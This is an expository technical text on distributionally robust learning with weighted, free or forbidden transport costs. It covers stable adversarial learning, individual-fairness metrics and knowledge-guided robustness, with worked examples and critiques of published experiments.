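Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a regression on two simulated features, S and V. The outcome is Y = 5S + S² plus noise, and S affects it in the same way in every environment. The outcome affects V, which equals αY plus noise, and α differs between environments. The training data have 180 records with α = 1 and 20 with α = −0.1. In the test environments, α ranges from −2 to 2.

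*Distributionally Robust Learning with Stable Adversarial Training* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the paper, gives a spread of 0.5 for S, 0.1 for the noise in Y and 1 for the noise in V. If these figures are variances, least squares in the environment with α = 1 fits 3.125S + 0.375V plus a constant, with an RMSE of 0.61, while a model that uses only S has an RMSE of 0.77. If α changes to −2, the RMSE of the least-squares model rises to 4.3, while that of the S-only model stays at 0.77.

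When S and V have equal transport costs, a small robustness budget can make the model favor V, the unreliable feature. Predicting Y from S alone takes a coefficient of 5, but predicting it from V alone takes only 0.93, because V varies much more than S. By the exact formula for linear regression, the worst-case RMSE is 0.77 + 5√δ with S alone and 0.96 + 0.93√δ with V alone, so V has the lower worst-case error above a budget of about 0.002. Standardizing the features removes nearly all of the difference in coefficients, but it doesn't make the robust model prefer S. Above a budget of 13.6, the best robust model for this environment has both coefficients at zero.

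With a transport budget of 20, Liu and colleagues found that weighting all features equally in the transport cost gave errors that varied less across the test environments than those of ordinary regression, but were much higher than those of their own method. Both coefficients shrank as they raised the budget from 0 to 20.

They call this over-pessimism, or the low confidence problem, and the extended paper measures it in a simulated classification task. Confidence here is the average probability that the model gives to the likelier class, so 0.5 is the minimum:

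| Budget | Accuracy, equal prices | Confidence, equal prices | Accuracy, learned weights | Confidence, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.765 | 0.702 | 0.799 | 0.759 |
| 0.1 | 0.581 | 0.585 | 0.812 | 0.785 |
| 1 | 0.377 | 0.529 | 0.818 | 0.811 |
| 10 | 0.361 | 0.504 | 0.824 | 0.817 |

At the largest budget, the classifier trained with the same transport cost for every feature was right 36% of the time. Liu and colleagues compare it to a random guess, but a random guess between two equally common classes is right half the time. So the classifier was probably worse than overly conservative, and the little signal left in it was misleading.

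*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) proves a tighter guarantee for Wasserstein robustness than for a competing method if the real shift is in the worst-case direction, but notes that real shifts often are not.

### A price for each feature

The method gives each feature a weight w_j of at least 1, and the smallest weight is exactly 1. The transport cost is

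$$c_w\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}\sum_j w_j^2\,(x'_j-x_j)^2 & \text{if } y'=y,\\ \infty & \text{if } y'\neq y.\end{cases}$$

This is a Mahalanobis cost with w_j² on the diagonal of Λ, so the penalty is √δ times the square root of Σβ_j²/w_j². With coefficients 2 and 1 and weights 3 and 1, the square root is √(4/9 + 1) ≈ 1.20, compared with 2.24 under equal prices. The coefficient of x₂ now carries the penalty. In the most harmful move, x₂ causes 69% of the rise in the prediction, up from 20%. (A formula in the extended paper divides by w_j instead of its square. That would give 1.53, which does not match the stated cost.)

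Every move keeps the label fixed, so a high weight on a feature means only that the feature rarely changes *without* the outcome changing too. It may still change along with the outcome. An adversary who changes a flat's size but keeps its price creates a record that the market would not produce, and a model trained to defend against such records has to rely less on size.

An adversary that can change features but not labels is well suited to unstable features. Suppose half of 100 photographs show waterbirds and half show landbirds. Water is in the background of 45 of the waterbirds and 5 of the landbirds, so a photograph with water shows a waterbird with probability 0.9. The adversary then puts 40 of the waterbirds that were on water on land, and 40 of the landbirds that were on land on water. The birds and labels stay the same, but a photograph with water now shows a waterbird with probability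 0.1. If each changed background adds 1 to the total transport cost, the average over the 100 photographs is 0.8. A model that still predicts well after this shift cannot depend much on the background.

Liu and colleagues assume that the features split into a stable group S and an unstable group V such that, in every environment,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S,V]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S],$$

and that the right-hand side is the same function of S everywhere. On this assumption, V adds nothing for anyone who knows S. Their own toy regression breaks the first half, since V had a least-squares coefficient of 0.375 alongside S. The method seems to need only the second half, a stable relation between S and the outcome. That is just as well, because effects of the outcome usually do carry extra information, and this is what tempts a model to use them.

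### How the algorithm chooses the weights

Nobody tells the algorithm which features are unstable. It looks for weights that make the robustly trained model do well in all training environments, according to the objective

$$R(w)=\text{average of the environments' losses}+\eta\,\big(\text{highest loss}-\text{lowest loss}\big),$$

where η is a number that the user chooses. Starting with all weights at 1, the algorithm alternates between two tasks:

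1. It trains the model with the current weights. Before each update of the coefficients, it moves every training record by a few small steps that raise the loss minus λ times the transport cost.
2. It computes R on the original records and estimates how R would respond to a change in each weight. The chain of effects runs from the weight to the moved records, from these to the coefficients, and from the coefficients to the losses. It then adjusts the weights and resets them so that the smallest is 1.

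The estimate in the second task is rough because it adds up effects along the training path. In the extended paper's check, a step along the estimated direction beat an equal-sized step in a random direction in 99.4% of 1000 trials. This is reassuring, although a random direction is a weak baseline.

The adversary in this algorithm raises the loss on the training data, while the feature weights depend on how much the loss differs between environments. The tuning method of Ohnemus and colleagues gives harmful moves a high transport cost, but this algorithm keeps the cost of a harmful move low if relying on the feature it changes makes losses differ between environments.

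### Results with learned weights

The main simulation has five stable features and five unstable ones, which are again effects of the outcome. The noise in the unstable features has a standard deviation between 0.2 and 1 in the three training environments and between 3 and 15 in the seven test environments. The table gives average errors over 15 runs. Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which the same predictor is best in every environment.

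| Method | Training, first | Training, third | Test, first | Test, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 0.281 | 0.341 | 0.461 | 0.824 |
| Equal prices | 0.282 | 0.399 | 0.599 | 1.165 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.287 | 0.329 | 0.345 | 0.504 |
| Learned weights | 0.324 | 0.331 | 0.357 | 0.458 |

Robust training with equal transport costs for all features did worse than ordinary regression. Any coefficient on an unstable feature multiplies that feature's noise, so the steep rise from 0.599 to 1.165 suggests that robust training with equal costs put larger coefficients on the unstable features than ordinary regression did. Learned weights reduced accuracy somewhat in the first training environment but improved it in the last test environment. However, invariant risk minimization, which also uses the environments, achieved most of the same gain.

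The comparison also put equal weights at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues tried them only at budgets of 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 80 and 100. In the classification task, accuracy under equal weights had already collapsed at a budget of 1, but at 0.01 it was only 3.4 points below that of the learned weights. A finer grid might have narrowed the gap considerably. In another simulation, where sample selection created the misleading correlation, equal weights helped a little. In its hardest version, the mean error was 0.572 without robustness, 0.532 with equal weights, 0.477 with invariant risk minimization and 0.452 with learned weights.

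The first of two tests on real records predicts the prices of houses sold in King County, Washington, in 2014 and 2015. The models are trained on houses built before 1920 and tested on newer ones. Learned weights gave the lowest errors from the third construction period onward, but did worse than equal weights and invariant risk minimization in the first two. The second test predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, with ten environments defined by demographic attributes. After training on 893 records from two of them, the model with learned weights had the lowest error rate in the remaining eight.

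The hardest test uses images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to sort them into two classes by digit, but colour also predicts the label in the training data. The correlation between colour and label is perfect in one training environment, which has 20,000 images, and weaker in another, which has 500. In the test data the correlation is reversed. Accuracy was 0.085 without robustness, 0.48 with equal feature weights, 0.51 with invariant risk minimization and 0.57 with learned weights, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

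The learned weights performed best, but by a small margin. Because 20% of the labels are randomly wrong, perfect digit recognition would score 0.80, and the method gained 7 of the 30 points available above guessing. One likely reason for the small gain is that the weights apply to 128 features from a neural network that Liu and colleagues trained beforehand. A network trained on images whose colour predicts the label will probably learn mostly colour, and may mix colour and shape within a single feature. If it does mix them, no weighting of the features can separate the two. Liu and colleagues leave combining the method with feature learning to future work.

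### A smaller set and a larger budget

Liu and colleagues count it as an advantage that the new ambiguity set is smaller than the equal-price set. The proof is short. Since every weight is at least 1, every move costs at least as much as before, so any plan that fits the budget under the new cost also fits it under the old one. (The printed proof has every move costing strictly more. That is false for moves of features with weight 1, but the conclusion does not need it.)

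Equal weights with the same budget therefore cover every shift that the method covers. The method's smaller set is better only if the shifts it leaves out will not happen. The theorem also holds for the wrong weights. In the toy regression, a weight of 10 on V and 1 on S also gives a smaller set, but a much worse one.

The benefit comes from using the lower penalty to allow a larger budget. With equal weights and a budget of 1, the coefficients 2 and 1 have a penalty of 2.24. With weights 3 and 1, the budget can rise to 3.46 for the same penalty. The set then covers a uniform change of 1.86 units in x₂ and 0.62 in x₁, compared with 1 unit in each before. Neither set contains the other. The user has given up some protection against changes in x₁ for more protection against changes in x₂, and whether that is a good trade depends on the weights.

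The algorithm does not make this exchange automatically, because it fixes the multiplier λ and lets the budget vary. With λ = 10, an RMSE of 1 and the same two coefficients, the exact regression formula gives a budget of 0.2 for equal weights and 0.02 for weights of 3 and 1. Raising a weight at a fixed λ therefore also cuts the budget, here by a factor of ten, so a user who wants the wider protection has to lower λ too.

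### What the environments have to reveal

If α equals 1 in both training environments of the toy regression, every model has the same expected loss in both. The gap is then zero apart from sampling noise, R reduces to the average loss, and nothing leads the algorithm to give V a low weight in the transport cost. The resulting model may well rely on V and fail when α changes. The weights can reflect only instabilities that appear in the training environments.

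The extended paper gives a condition under which dropping the unstable features lowers R. Suppose these features lower the loss by at most A in any environment, and every model that uses them has a gap of more than B. The condition is then that η exceeds A/B. As stated, it cannot hold when the stable model has no gap, because a tiny coefficient on V creates only a tiny gap. Dropping V can still lower R, because a tiny coefficient also reduces the loss only slightly. In the toy regression with squared error, a small coefficient h on V lowers the average loss by about 0.54h and creates a gap of about 1.32h, so V drops out if η is above 0.41.

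A large η is also risky, because with two environments and η above ½, raising the loss in the easier environment improves R if the other loss stays the same. This is harmless if the reliable model does equally well in both. But if outcomes are noisier in one hospital than in the other, even the best model has a gap between its losses, and the objective rewards weights that predict worse in the less noisy hospital. Small environments add to the problem because, with 20 records and normal errors, the average squared error is typically off by about 30%.

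Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, avoid the gap and the alternating algorithm by comparing how the features and the outcome vary together in two environments. Their set is not a transport set. It limits the matrix of average squares and products of all variables, and it stretches along the directions in which the two environments differ. The worst-case squared error over the set has an exact form,

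$$\text{average error of the two environments}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,(\beta-\beta^\star)^\top |G_\Delta|\,(\beta-\beta^\star).$$

Here G_Δ is the difference between the two environments' matrices for the features, and the bars turn its negative eigenvalues positive. At the coefficients β*, a small change affects the errors in both environments equally. The parameter γ controls the size of the set. At γ = 0, the method is ordinary least squares on the pooled data, and as γ grows, its coefficients approach β*.

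In the toy regression with centred variables, the equations for β* are 2.75b = 0 and 2.75a + 12.97b = 14.41, where a is the coefficient of S and b is the coefficient of V. The solution is a = 5.24 and b = 0, so the method drops V and keeps S at nearly its true coefficient of 5, without any search over weights. If α is the same in both environments, all the numbers in these equations become zero, so every model satisfies them and the method falls back to pooled least squares.

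G_Δ may also be singular because the environments differ in only a few features. The equations then have either infinitely many solutions, which is harmless for the worst-case error, or none. If there are none, Berarducci and colleagues suggest adding functions of the features until a solution exists. This assumes that the average outcome given the enlarged set of features is the same in both environments, but a change in the outcome given the features may be why the equations have no solution.

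Other methods for several environments have the same limit. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) introduces distributional robustness via invariant gradients, which protects against shifts in directions that depend on the differences seen in training. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) deals with directions that did not shift in training. Its algorithm estimates which directions shifted between the training environments, then computes the worst loss consistent with the data. *GRIT* (2025) uses pairs of records that should differ only in unstable ways, such as the same object on two backgrounds. It requires the pairs to cover the relevant unstable directions and to be precise enough that the method does not discard stable signals. Both requirements apply equally to learned weights.

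### Other evidence for the weights

When environments are few or too similar, expert judgment may be a better guide to feature weights than the data. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Justin and colleagues, 2025) bases each feature's weight on how likely the feature is to stay within a given range of its old value. If an expert is 90% sure that a feature will shift by at most 0.5, its weight is −log(0.1)/0.5 ≈ 4.6. If the expert is 50% sure that it will shift by at most 1, the weight is 0.69. The transport cost is the sum of the weighted changes, without squaring, and labels stay fixed. With numerical features only, the penalty is the budget times the largest ratio of a coefficient to its feature's weight. For coefficients 2 and 1 with these two weights, the ratios are 0.43 and 1.44, so x₂ again sets the penalty. Compared with the leading earlier model,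 which treats all features as equally likely to shift, average AUC rose by up to 18% and average calibration error fell by up to 36%. These are the best results among the datasets, so typical gains are smaller.

Repeated records of the same object can also determine the transport cost. *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017) considers changes in style features, such as the lighting of a photograph, while the label and the object's identity stay fixed. It bases the transport cost of changing these features on how much they vary among records of the same object, so common variations have a low cost.

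When the unstable attribute is recorded, the transport cost does not need to account for it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) divides the bird photographs into four groups by label and background. The adversary can change the groups' shares freely, for example by making waterbirds on land much more common. It can transport data only within a group, and the limit on transport is larger for groups with fewer records. This removes the high transport cost of enlarging a distant group, which no weighting of the features would do, but it requires knowing in advance that the background matters.

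With many environments, one can learn the set directly instead of learning weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, treat each environment as a random draw from a population of environments and estimate the region where new draws will fall, with a guarantee on the probability. They also discuss an older remedy for over-pessimism, which draws a Wasserstein ball around each environment and keeps only the distributions that lie in all the balls. This method needs a radius for each ball, which is hard to choose without prior knowledge, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of environments.

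## Directions made free and directions made forbidden

Any finite weight on a feature leaves some trade-off between fitting the data and guarding against shifts. The trade-off disappears when a price reaches zero or infinity. To see how, take a direction v of length one in the space of features. Let a squared move along v cost p per unit, and let moves perpendicular to v cost the ordinary squared distance. This is a Mahalanobis cost, so its penalty is √δ times

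$$\sqrt{\|\beta_\perp\|^2+\frac{(\beta\cdot v)^2}{p}},$$

where β_⊥ is the part of the coefficients perpendicular to v. For the coefficients 2 and 1 and the direction (1, 1), β_⊥ is (0.5, −0.5) and β·v is 2.12:

| Price p along (1, 1) | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite |
| 0.01 | 21.2 |
| 0.25 | 4.30 |
| 1 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 0.74 |
| Infinite | 0.71 |

When moves along v have zero transport cost, they act like changes to a free feature, and the penalty is infinite at any budget unless the model ignores them, which here means β·v = 0. Coefficients that satisfy this condition have the ordinary penalty √δ‖β‖. In the two-feature example, only multiples of x₁ − x₂ remain. If the features have a limited range, the loss stays finite, but the budget still doesn't limit the free moves. Zero transport cost therefore constrains the model in a way that neither more data nor a smaller budget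 relaxes.

Giving a direction infinite transport cost has a much milder effect than giving it zero cost. It removes one term from the penalty, so the model can depend on that direction without limit. A feature-only cost already forbids changes to the label in this way. In *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) prove that, for general smooth losses and small budgets, the slope of the loss along a forbidden direction drops out of the penalty. Their theorem allows infinite costs but not zero costs between distinct points.

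### Fairness as a zero price

The best-known use of free directions is in fairness. In 2011 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed *individual fairness*, the requirement that a model treat similar people similarly. *Black Loans Matter* (Weber, Botros and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which a bank accepts 80% of one type of Black applicant and 20% of another, but 60% and 40% of the white applicants who match them in everything but race. If the types are equally common, the bank accepts 50% of each group, so a check on group averages can miss violations of individual fairness.

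Auditors look for this kind of unfairness by changing one attribute and comparing outcomes. In *SenSeI*, Yurochkin and Sun (2020) describe a field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés that had randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turn such an audit into a transport cost. They choose a set of sensitive directions, such as those in which names differ, and let P be the matrix that projects a record onto the space these directions span. The cost is

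$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}(x'-x)^\top(I-P)(x'-x) & \text{if } y'=y,\\ \infty & \text{if } y'\neq y.\end{cases}$$

Moves within the sensitive space are free, and all other moves keep their usual transport cost. The adversary acts as the auditor and can change the sensitive part of every record without limit, but has only a small budget for other changes. The later paper *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same kind of distance to certify how far a network's output can change between similar people. Image transformations such as small rotations could also be made free.

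### How to find the free directions

Yurochkin and colleagues use three ways to choose the directions, which differ in what the user has to know.

An expert can specify free directions by listing inputs that should all be treated the same. For a task with words as inputs, one such list has 94 first names. An embedding represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers, and the vectors for the 94 names become the free directions, so up to 94 of the 300 dimensions are free.

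A larger, less selective list of names can replace the expert's. One such list contains about 11,000 baby names from New York City, only 32 of which are on the expert's list. The directions to ignore are then the 50 in which the embeddings of these names vary most (the leading singular vectors), on the reasoning that names differ only in ways that shouldn't matter.

If the data record the sensitive attribute, a classifier trained to predict it can find the direction to make free. One income-prediction study fit a logistic regression that predicts gender from the other features, then made movement free along its coefficient vector and along the recorded gender and race. This catches some stand-ins for gender, since occupation or marital status can reveal it. Weber and colleagues recommend the same approach for lending, where a zip code can stand in for race. They expect intuitively that a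 classifier trained this way should also treat the groups equally on average.

That expectation can fail. Suppose two groups differ by 1 in their average x₁ and have the same average x₂. Within each group, the features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The best classifier of group membership then has coefficients proportional to (2, −1), because subtracting part of x₂ removes some of the variation in x₁ within each group. Making (2, −1) free allows the model x₁ + 2x₂, whose average prediction still differs by 1 between the groups. Making the difference between the group averages, (1, 0), free instead would force the model to drop x₁, which closes the gap. The choice depends on whether the user wants to stop the model from recognizing the group or to equalize average predictions.

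Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, learn the whole matrix from pairs of records that people have labelled as comparable or not. They also test whether making directions free removes useful information from word embeddings. When distances ignore the 50 main directions of variation among 1,200 baby names, five of seven objectionable associations, such as those between ethnic names and unpleasant words, are no longer statistically significant. Harmless associations remain, such as flowers being closer than insects to pleasant words, although that effect shrinks from 1.58 to 1.27.

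### Training against free moves

As in Stable Adversarial Learning, training alternates between moving records and updating the model on the moved records, but here λ is not fixed. The algorithm raises λ if the average cost of the moves exceeds the budget and lowers it if the average is below the budget.

The search for each altered record has two stages. In the first, the record moves only within the free space for a fixed number of steps. Moves there have no cost, so only the number and size of the steps limit how far it goes. In the second, the record can move in any direction, and moves outside the free space use up the budget. Yurochkin and colleagues observe that first-stage steps that are too small can leave the unfairness in place, while large ones do not seem to hurt. This agrees with the theory, which puts no limit on free moves. Because the search does limit them, the trained network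 is only approximately insensitive to the free directions, whereas the exact solution would be completely insensitive.

### Names and sentiment

The first experiment trains a network to tell positive words, such as "smart", from negative ones, such as "anxiety". Names are neither, so a fair network should give them all the same score. The race gap is the difference in average score between 49 names typical of white Americans and 45 names typical of African Americans, and the gender gap is the same difference between female and male names. The cuisine gap is the difference in score between "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food", which contain no names. All figures are averages over ten runs.

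| Method | Accuracy, % | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95 | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Robust, Euclidean cost | 94 | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Learned directions deleted from the data | 94 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| Robust, learned directions free | 94 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Robust, expert's list free | 93 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

Euclidean robustness roughly halved the race gap and free directions nearly closed it, with accuracy one or two points lower. The expert's list did best on names, as expected, because the test uses the same names. On the cuisine test it did only slightly better than Euclidean robustness and much worse than the learned directions. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness over-fitting and warn against expert knowledge that is too specific. The learned directions passed the cuisine test, but that test is a single pair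 of sentences, which is weak evidence of general fairness.

The network in the row for deleted directions never receives the sensitive part of a word, so free moves cannot harm it. Yet its race gap was more than three times that of the robust network. Names must also differ outside the 50 deleted directions, and the robust network is evidently less sensitive to those differences too. Training against moves that use up budget probably explains part of this lower sensitivity, since Euclidean robustness also reduced the gaps. A run with free directions and a zero budget would have separated this effect from that of the free moves, but the experiment did not include one.

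### Income, and what a free direction can cost

In the second experiment, a classifier predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, using census records of 45,222 people. Only a quarter of them are high earners, so performance is measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners. Spouse consistency is the share of people whose prediction stays the same when the record says "wife" instead of "husband". Gender and race consistency is the share whose prediction stays the same when those two attributes are changed. The gender gap summarizes how much the classifier's accuracy on high earners and on low earners differs between men and women.

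| Method | Balanced accuracy, % | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9 | .848 | .865 | .179 |
| Directions deleted from the data | 82.7 | .868 | 1.00 | .145 |
| Free directions | 78.9 | .934 | .984 | .068 |
| Free directions, matrix learned from pairs | 79.4 | .966 | .987 | .065 |

Spouse consistency improved even though the husband and wife columns were not among the free directions. The gender classifier could use those columns, however. Balanced accuracy fell by four points. Most of that fall cannot be due to exact insensitivity to the chosen directions, because deleting those directions also achieved this and lowered balanced accuracy by only 0.2 points. The fourth row comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, whose learned matrix did better than the simple projection on every measure.

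Yurochkin and Sun argue that the method ties fairness to accuracy too closely, because the adversary looks for moves that raise the loss. Their alternative, SenSeI, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty on how much the model's output changes when records move at low transport cost. The user can adjust the weight on this penalty. At a high weight, balanced accuracy on the census data fell further, to 76.8%, and the gender gap shrank to .043.

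The other SenSeI experiments show that the loss of accuracy depends on the task. One experiment predicted a person's occupation from a short biography, with free movement along the changes caused by swapping male and female pronouns. Balanced accuracy was .842 with ordinary training and with the older robust method, and .843 with SenSeI. Another detected abusive comments, with free swaps between identity words such as "gay" and "straight". Balanced accuracy fell from .807 with ordinary training to .794 with the older robust method and .791 with SenSeI. The share of comments whose classification stayed the same under all 50 swaps rose from .621 with ordinary training to .729 with the older robust method and .773 with SenSeI.

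A model loses more explained variance when more of its information lies along the free direction. Suppose the best model for two uncorrelated, standardized features is 2x₁ + x₂, which explains 5 units of the outcome's variance. If (1, −1) is free, the best remaining model is 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, which explains 4.5 units. If (1, 1) is free, the best remaining model is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which explains only 0.5 units, 90% less than the original model.

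Sometimes that information is legitimate. Suppose a blood marker below 12 indicates illness in women, while the limit for men is 13. If changing the recorded sex is free, the model must give a man and a woman at 12.5 the same answer, and it will be wrong about one of them. Yurochkin and Sun illustrate their method with data in which outcomes differ along the free direction, and they treat the difference as a bias that training should correct. That is often right for hiring and lending, but wrong for the blood marker. The training data look the same in both cases, so a user cannot tell which one applies from a drop in accuracy on held-out data. In the census data, 31% of men and 11% of women earn at least $50,000, and any model that ignores gender and its proxies loses some accuracy in predicting recorded income, whether or not those incomes are fair.

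Another problem is that changing a person's recorded gender leaves everything that gender may have influenced unchanged. Causal versions of these costs address this.

### When the cost itself is wrong

Directions learned from data will be slightly off. Yurochkin and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. Let e be the largest error in the transport cost of any move, and let L be the most that the loss can change per unit of distance under the learned cost. Then the worst-case loss under the correct cost exceeds the one computed in training by at most

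$$\frac{L\,e}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

plus terms for sampling error that shrink as the number of records grows.

Any transport plan that costs δ under the correct cost function costs at most δ + e under the learned one. The worst-case loss under the correct cost with budget δ is therefore at most the worst-case loss under the learned cost with budget δ + e. Each extra unit of budget raises the worst-case loss by at most λ, the rate at which the dual formula converts transport cost into loss. Since λ is at most L/√δ, the extra budget e adds at most eL/√δ, which gives the bound. This error term does not depend on the number of records, so more training data reduces it only if it also improves the directions.

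The bound is loose at small budgets. Suppose records are at most 1 apart and the learned free direction is off by 5 degrees. The largest error in the cost is about sin 5° ≈ 0.087. With a budget of 0.1, the value used for the sentiment task, the bound is 0.28L, while the intended adversary can raise the average loss by at most √0.1·L ≈ 0.32L. With a budget of 0.001, the value used for the income task, the bound is 2.8L. Moving a record within the data can raise its loss by at most L, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that budget.

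The theorem's assumptions are also stricter than they look. Two records that differ only along a free direction are at distance zero, so the limit on how fast the loss can change means the loss must be the same on both. The theorem therefore covers only models that are exactly insensitive to the learned directions, and the trained networks do not meet this condition.

Mukherjee and colleagues bound the error e in the projection when the directions come from a list of comparable records. One part of the bound shrinks as the list grows. The other part is 1/(r − 1), where r is the ratio of the weakest sensitive variation in the list to the strongest variation of any other kind. This part is 0.25 when r is 5. When r is 2 it is 1, which makes the bound uninformative because two such projections never differ by more than 1. A list of names that vary in ethnicity and gender but also in something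 relevant to the task would therefore give poor directions, however long it is.

### Forbidden directions from an earlier model

The bound needs a finite error e, so it does not help someone who forbids a direction by mistake. The main method that forbids directions is *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which is meant for users with few records of their own and access to a model trained elsewhere, such as a hospital that can use a risk model fitted to a national database. If the earlier model has coefficients θ, the cost is the usual feature-only cost, and any move that changes the earlier model's prediction has an infinite price:

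$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}\|x'-x\|^2 & \text{if } y'=y \text{ and } \theta\cdot x'=\theta\cdot x,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A permitted move u satisfies θ·u = 0, so for any number k, β·u = (β − kθ)·u. The rise in the prediction from a permitted move of length one is therefore at most ‖β − kθ‖_*, and the tightest limit comes from the best k. Duality shows that the adversary can reach this limit. With Euclidean distance one can see it directly, because the best k leaves the part of β perpendicular to θ, and the adversary is free to move along that part. The rest of the regression derivation goes through unchanged:

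$$\text{worst-case RMSE}=\mathrm{RMSE}+\sqrt{\delta}\,\min_k\|\beta-k\theta\|_* .$$

The penalty is the distance from the coefficients to the line through zero and θ. For the coefficients 2 and 1 and an earlier model with equal weights, θ = (1, 1), the nearest point on the line is (1.5, 1.5). The distance is the length of (0.5, −0.5), or 0.71, as in the last row of the opening table. If the length of a move is the largest change in any feature, the penalty falls from 3 to 1. If it is the sum of the absolute changes, the penalty falls from 2 to 0.5.

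Because k is free, the earlier model has to be right only up to a scale. Suppose the apartment model, with coefficients of 4 thousand euros per square metre and −30 per kilometre from the station, comes from a town where prices are half as high. The right local coefficients are then 8 and −60, and they are not penalised. Even reversing all the earlier model's signs does no harm, since k can be negative. As the budget grows, the method tends towards a rescaled copy of the earlier model, with k fitted to the new data, whereas the ordinary feature-only cost tends towards a model with no features.

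But this leaves a gap in the protection. The adversary can enlarge a flat by 7.5 square metres only by also moving it a kilometre farther from the station, so that the earlier prediction stays the same. If a new surveyor overstates every flat by 5 square metres, the earlier model's predictions rise by 20,000 euros, so the shift lies outside the ambiguity set at any budget. The local model with coefficients 8 and −60 is then off by 40,000 euros on every flat, though its penalty is still zero. A metric learned from labels has a similar weakness, because in both cases the features that matter most for prediction get the least protection.

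When several earlier models are combined, the penalty is the distance from the new model's coefficient vector to the span of theirs. Each additional independent model removes one more direction in which the adversary can move the data. With as many independent models as features, the adversary cannot move the data at all, and the method reduces to ordinary training.

The user can also express partial trust by replacing the infinite cost with an extra cost of λ(θ·u)², where λ is now a number the user chooses. With Euclidean distance, the cost along the earlier coefficients is 1 + λ‖θ‖². For θ = (1, 1) and λ = 1.5, this cost is 4 and the two-feature penalty is 1.27.

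Wrongly forbidding a direction is easier to recover from than wrongly making one free. When the budget is small, the whole penalty is small, so a forbidden direction hardly affects the fitted model, but a free direction removes the information it carries at every budget.

### When earlier knowledge misleads

The experiments with earlier models are all simulations with no shift between training and test data, so they measure how much using an earlier model helps with small samples. In the first, a classifier has 150 features, of which 50 matter. The earlier model is trained on 800 records from a related population, and the new population supplies only 20, 50 or 80 training records, plus an equal number for choosing the budget. The correlation between the coefficients that generate the two populations determines how useful the earlier model can be. The table gives accuracy on new data at full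 signal strength, averaged over 100 runs.

| Training records | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.95 | No earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | .587 | .647 | .714 | .817 | .565 |
| 50 | .586 | .647 | .713 | .823 | .619 |
| 80 | .583 | .646 | .713 | .823 | .654 |

With 20 records, even a weakly related earlier model helps. With 50 records, an earlier model does harm at a correlation of 0.3, and with 80 it also does slight harm at 0.5. The paper states that transfer significantly outperforms training without the earlier model, which is true of most of the table but not of these cells. The competing transfer method, Trans-GLM, fails in the same cells.

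The columns also show that accuracy hardly changes as the new data grow from 20 to 80 records, so the fitted classifier must stay close to the earlier one. The strict version of the method offers no good alternative, because no budget gives the ordinary penalized classifier in the last column. A budget of zero gives an unpenalized fit with more features than records, and a very large budget gives the earlier model rescaled. A finite λ would make the ordinary penalized classifier available, since the earlier model has no influence at λ = 0.

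The simulations test a finite λ only for linear regression with 100 correlated features. There, its R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, was within 0.003 of the strict version's. But the smallest λ tested was 0.125, and by a rough calculation that still makes the transport cost of moves along the earlier coefficients more than twice that of other moves.

The regression results look much better for the method. With 50 records and a correlation of 0.3, R² was 0.585 with the strict method and 0.108 without the earlier model. Much of this difference probably comes from a weak baseline. An earlier model at that correlation carries little information about the new coefficients. With 50 records for 100 features, choosing the smallest coefficients that fit the records exactly should explain about half the variance. With 90 records, the figures were 0.806 and 0.758, which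 is a more believable gain.

In a third set of simulations, three earlier models contributed to the true coefficients. The method generally beat a competitor, Trans-Lasso, when the contributions were unequal. With equal contributions and 50 records, Trans-Lasso did better unless the combined earlier knowledge was very accurate. Trans-Lasso scored 0.628 against the method's 0.565 at a correlation of 0.7, and 0.889 against 0.916 at 0.95.

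A user who does not know how closely the two populations are related can also fit the ordinary robust model and compare both models on held-out records. In the classification simulations with 80 records and a correlation of 0.3, the models' accuracy differed by 7 points, a gap that has a fair chance of showing up even in a modest held-out set.

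## Costs that follow cause and effect

The costs so far don't account for some features causing others. Suppose a lender's records contain schooling and income, and each extra unit of schooling raises income by 2. Under squared Euclidean distance, the adversary can add one unit of schooling to an applicant's record and leave income unchanged at a cost of 1. Raising schooling by 1 and income by 2, as would have happened had the applicant stayed in school longer, costs 1² + 2² = 5. Because the realistic change costs more, the adversary can use much of its budget on records that would rarely occur.

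### Moving a cause and letting its effects follow

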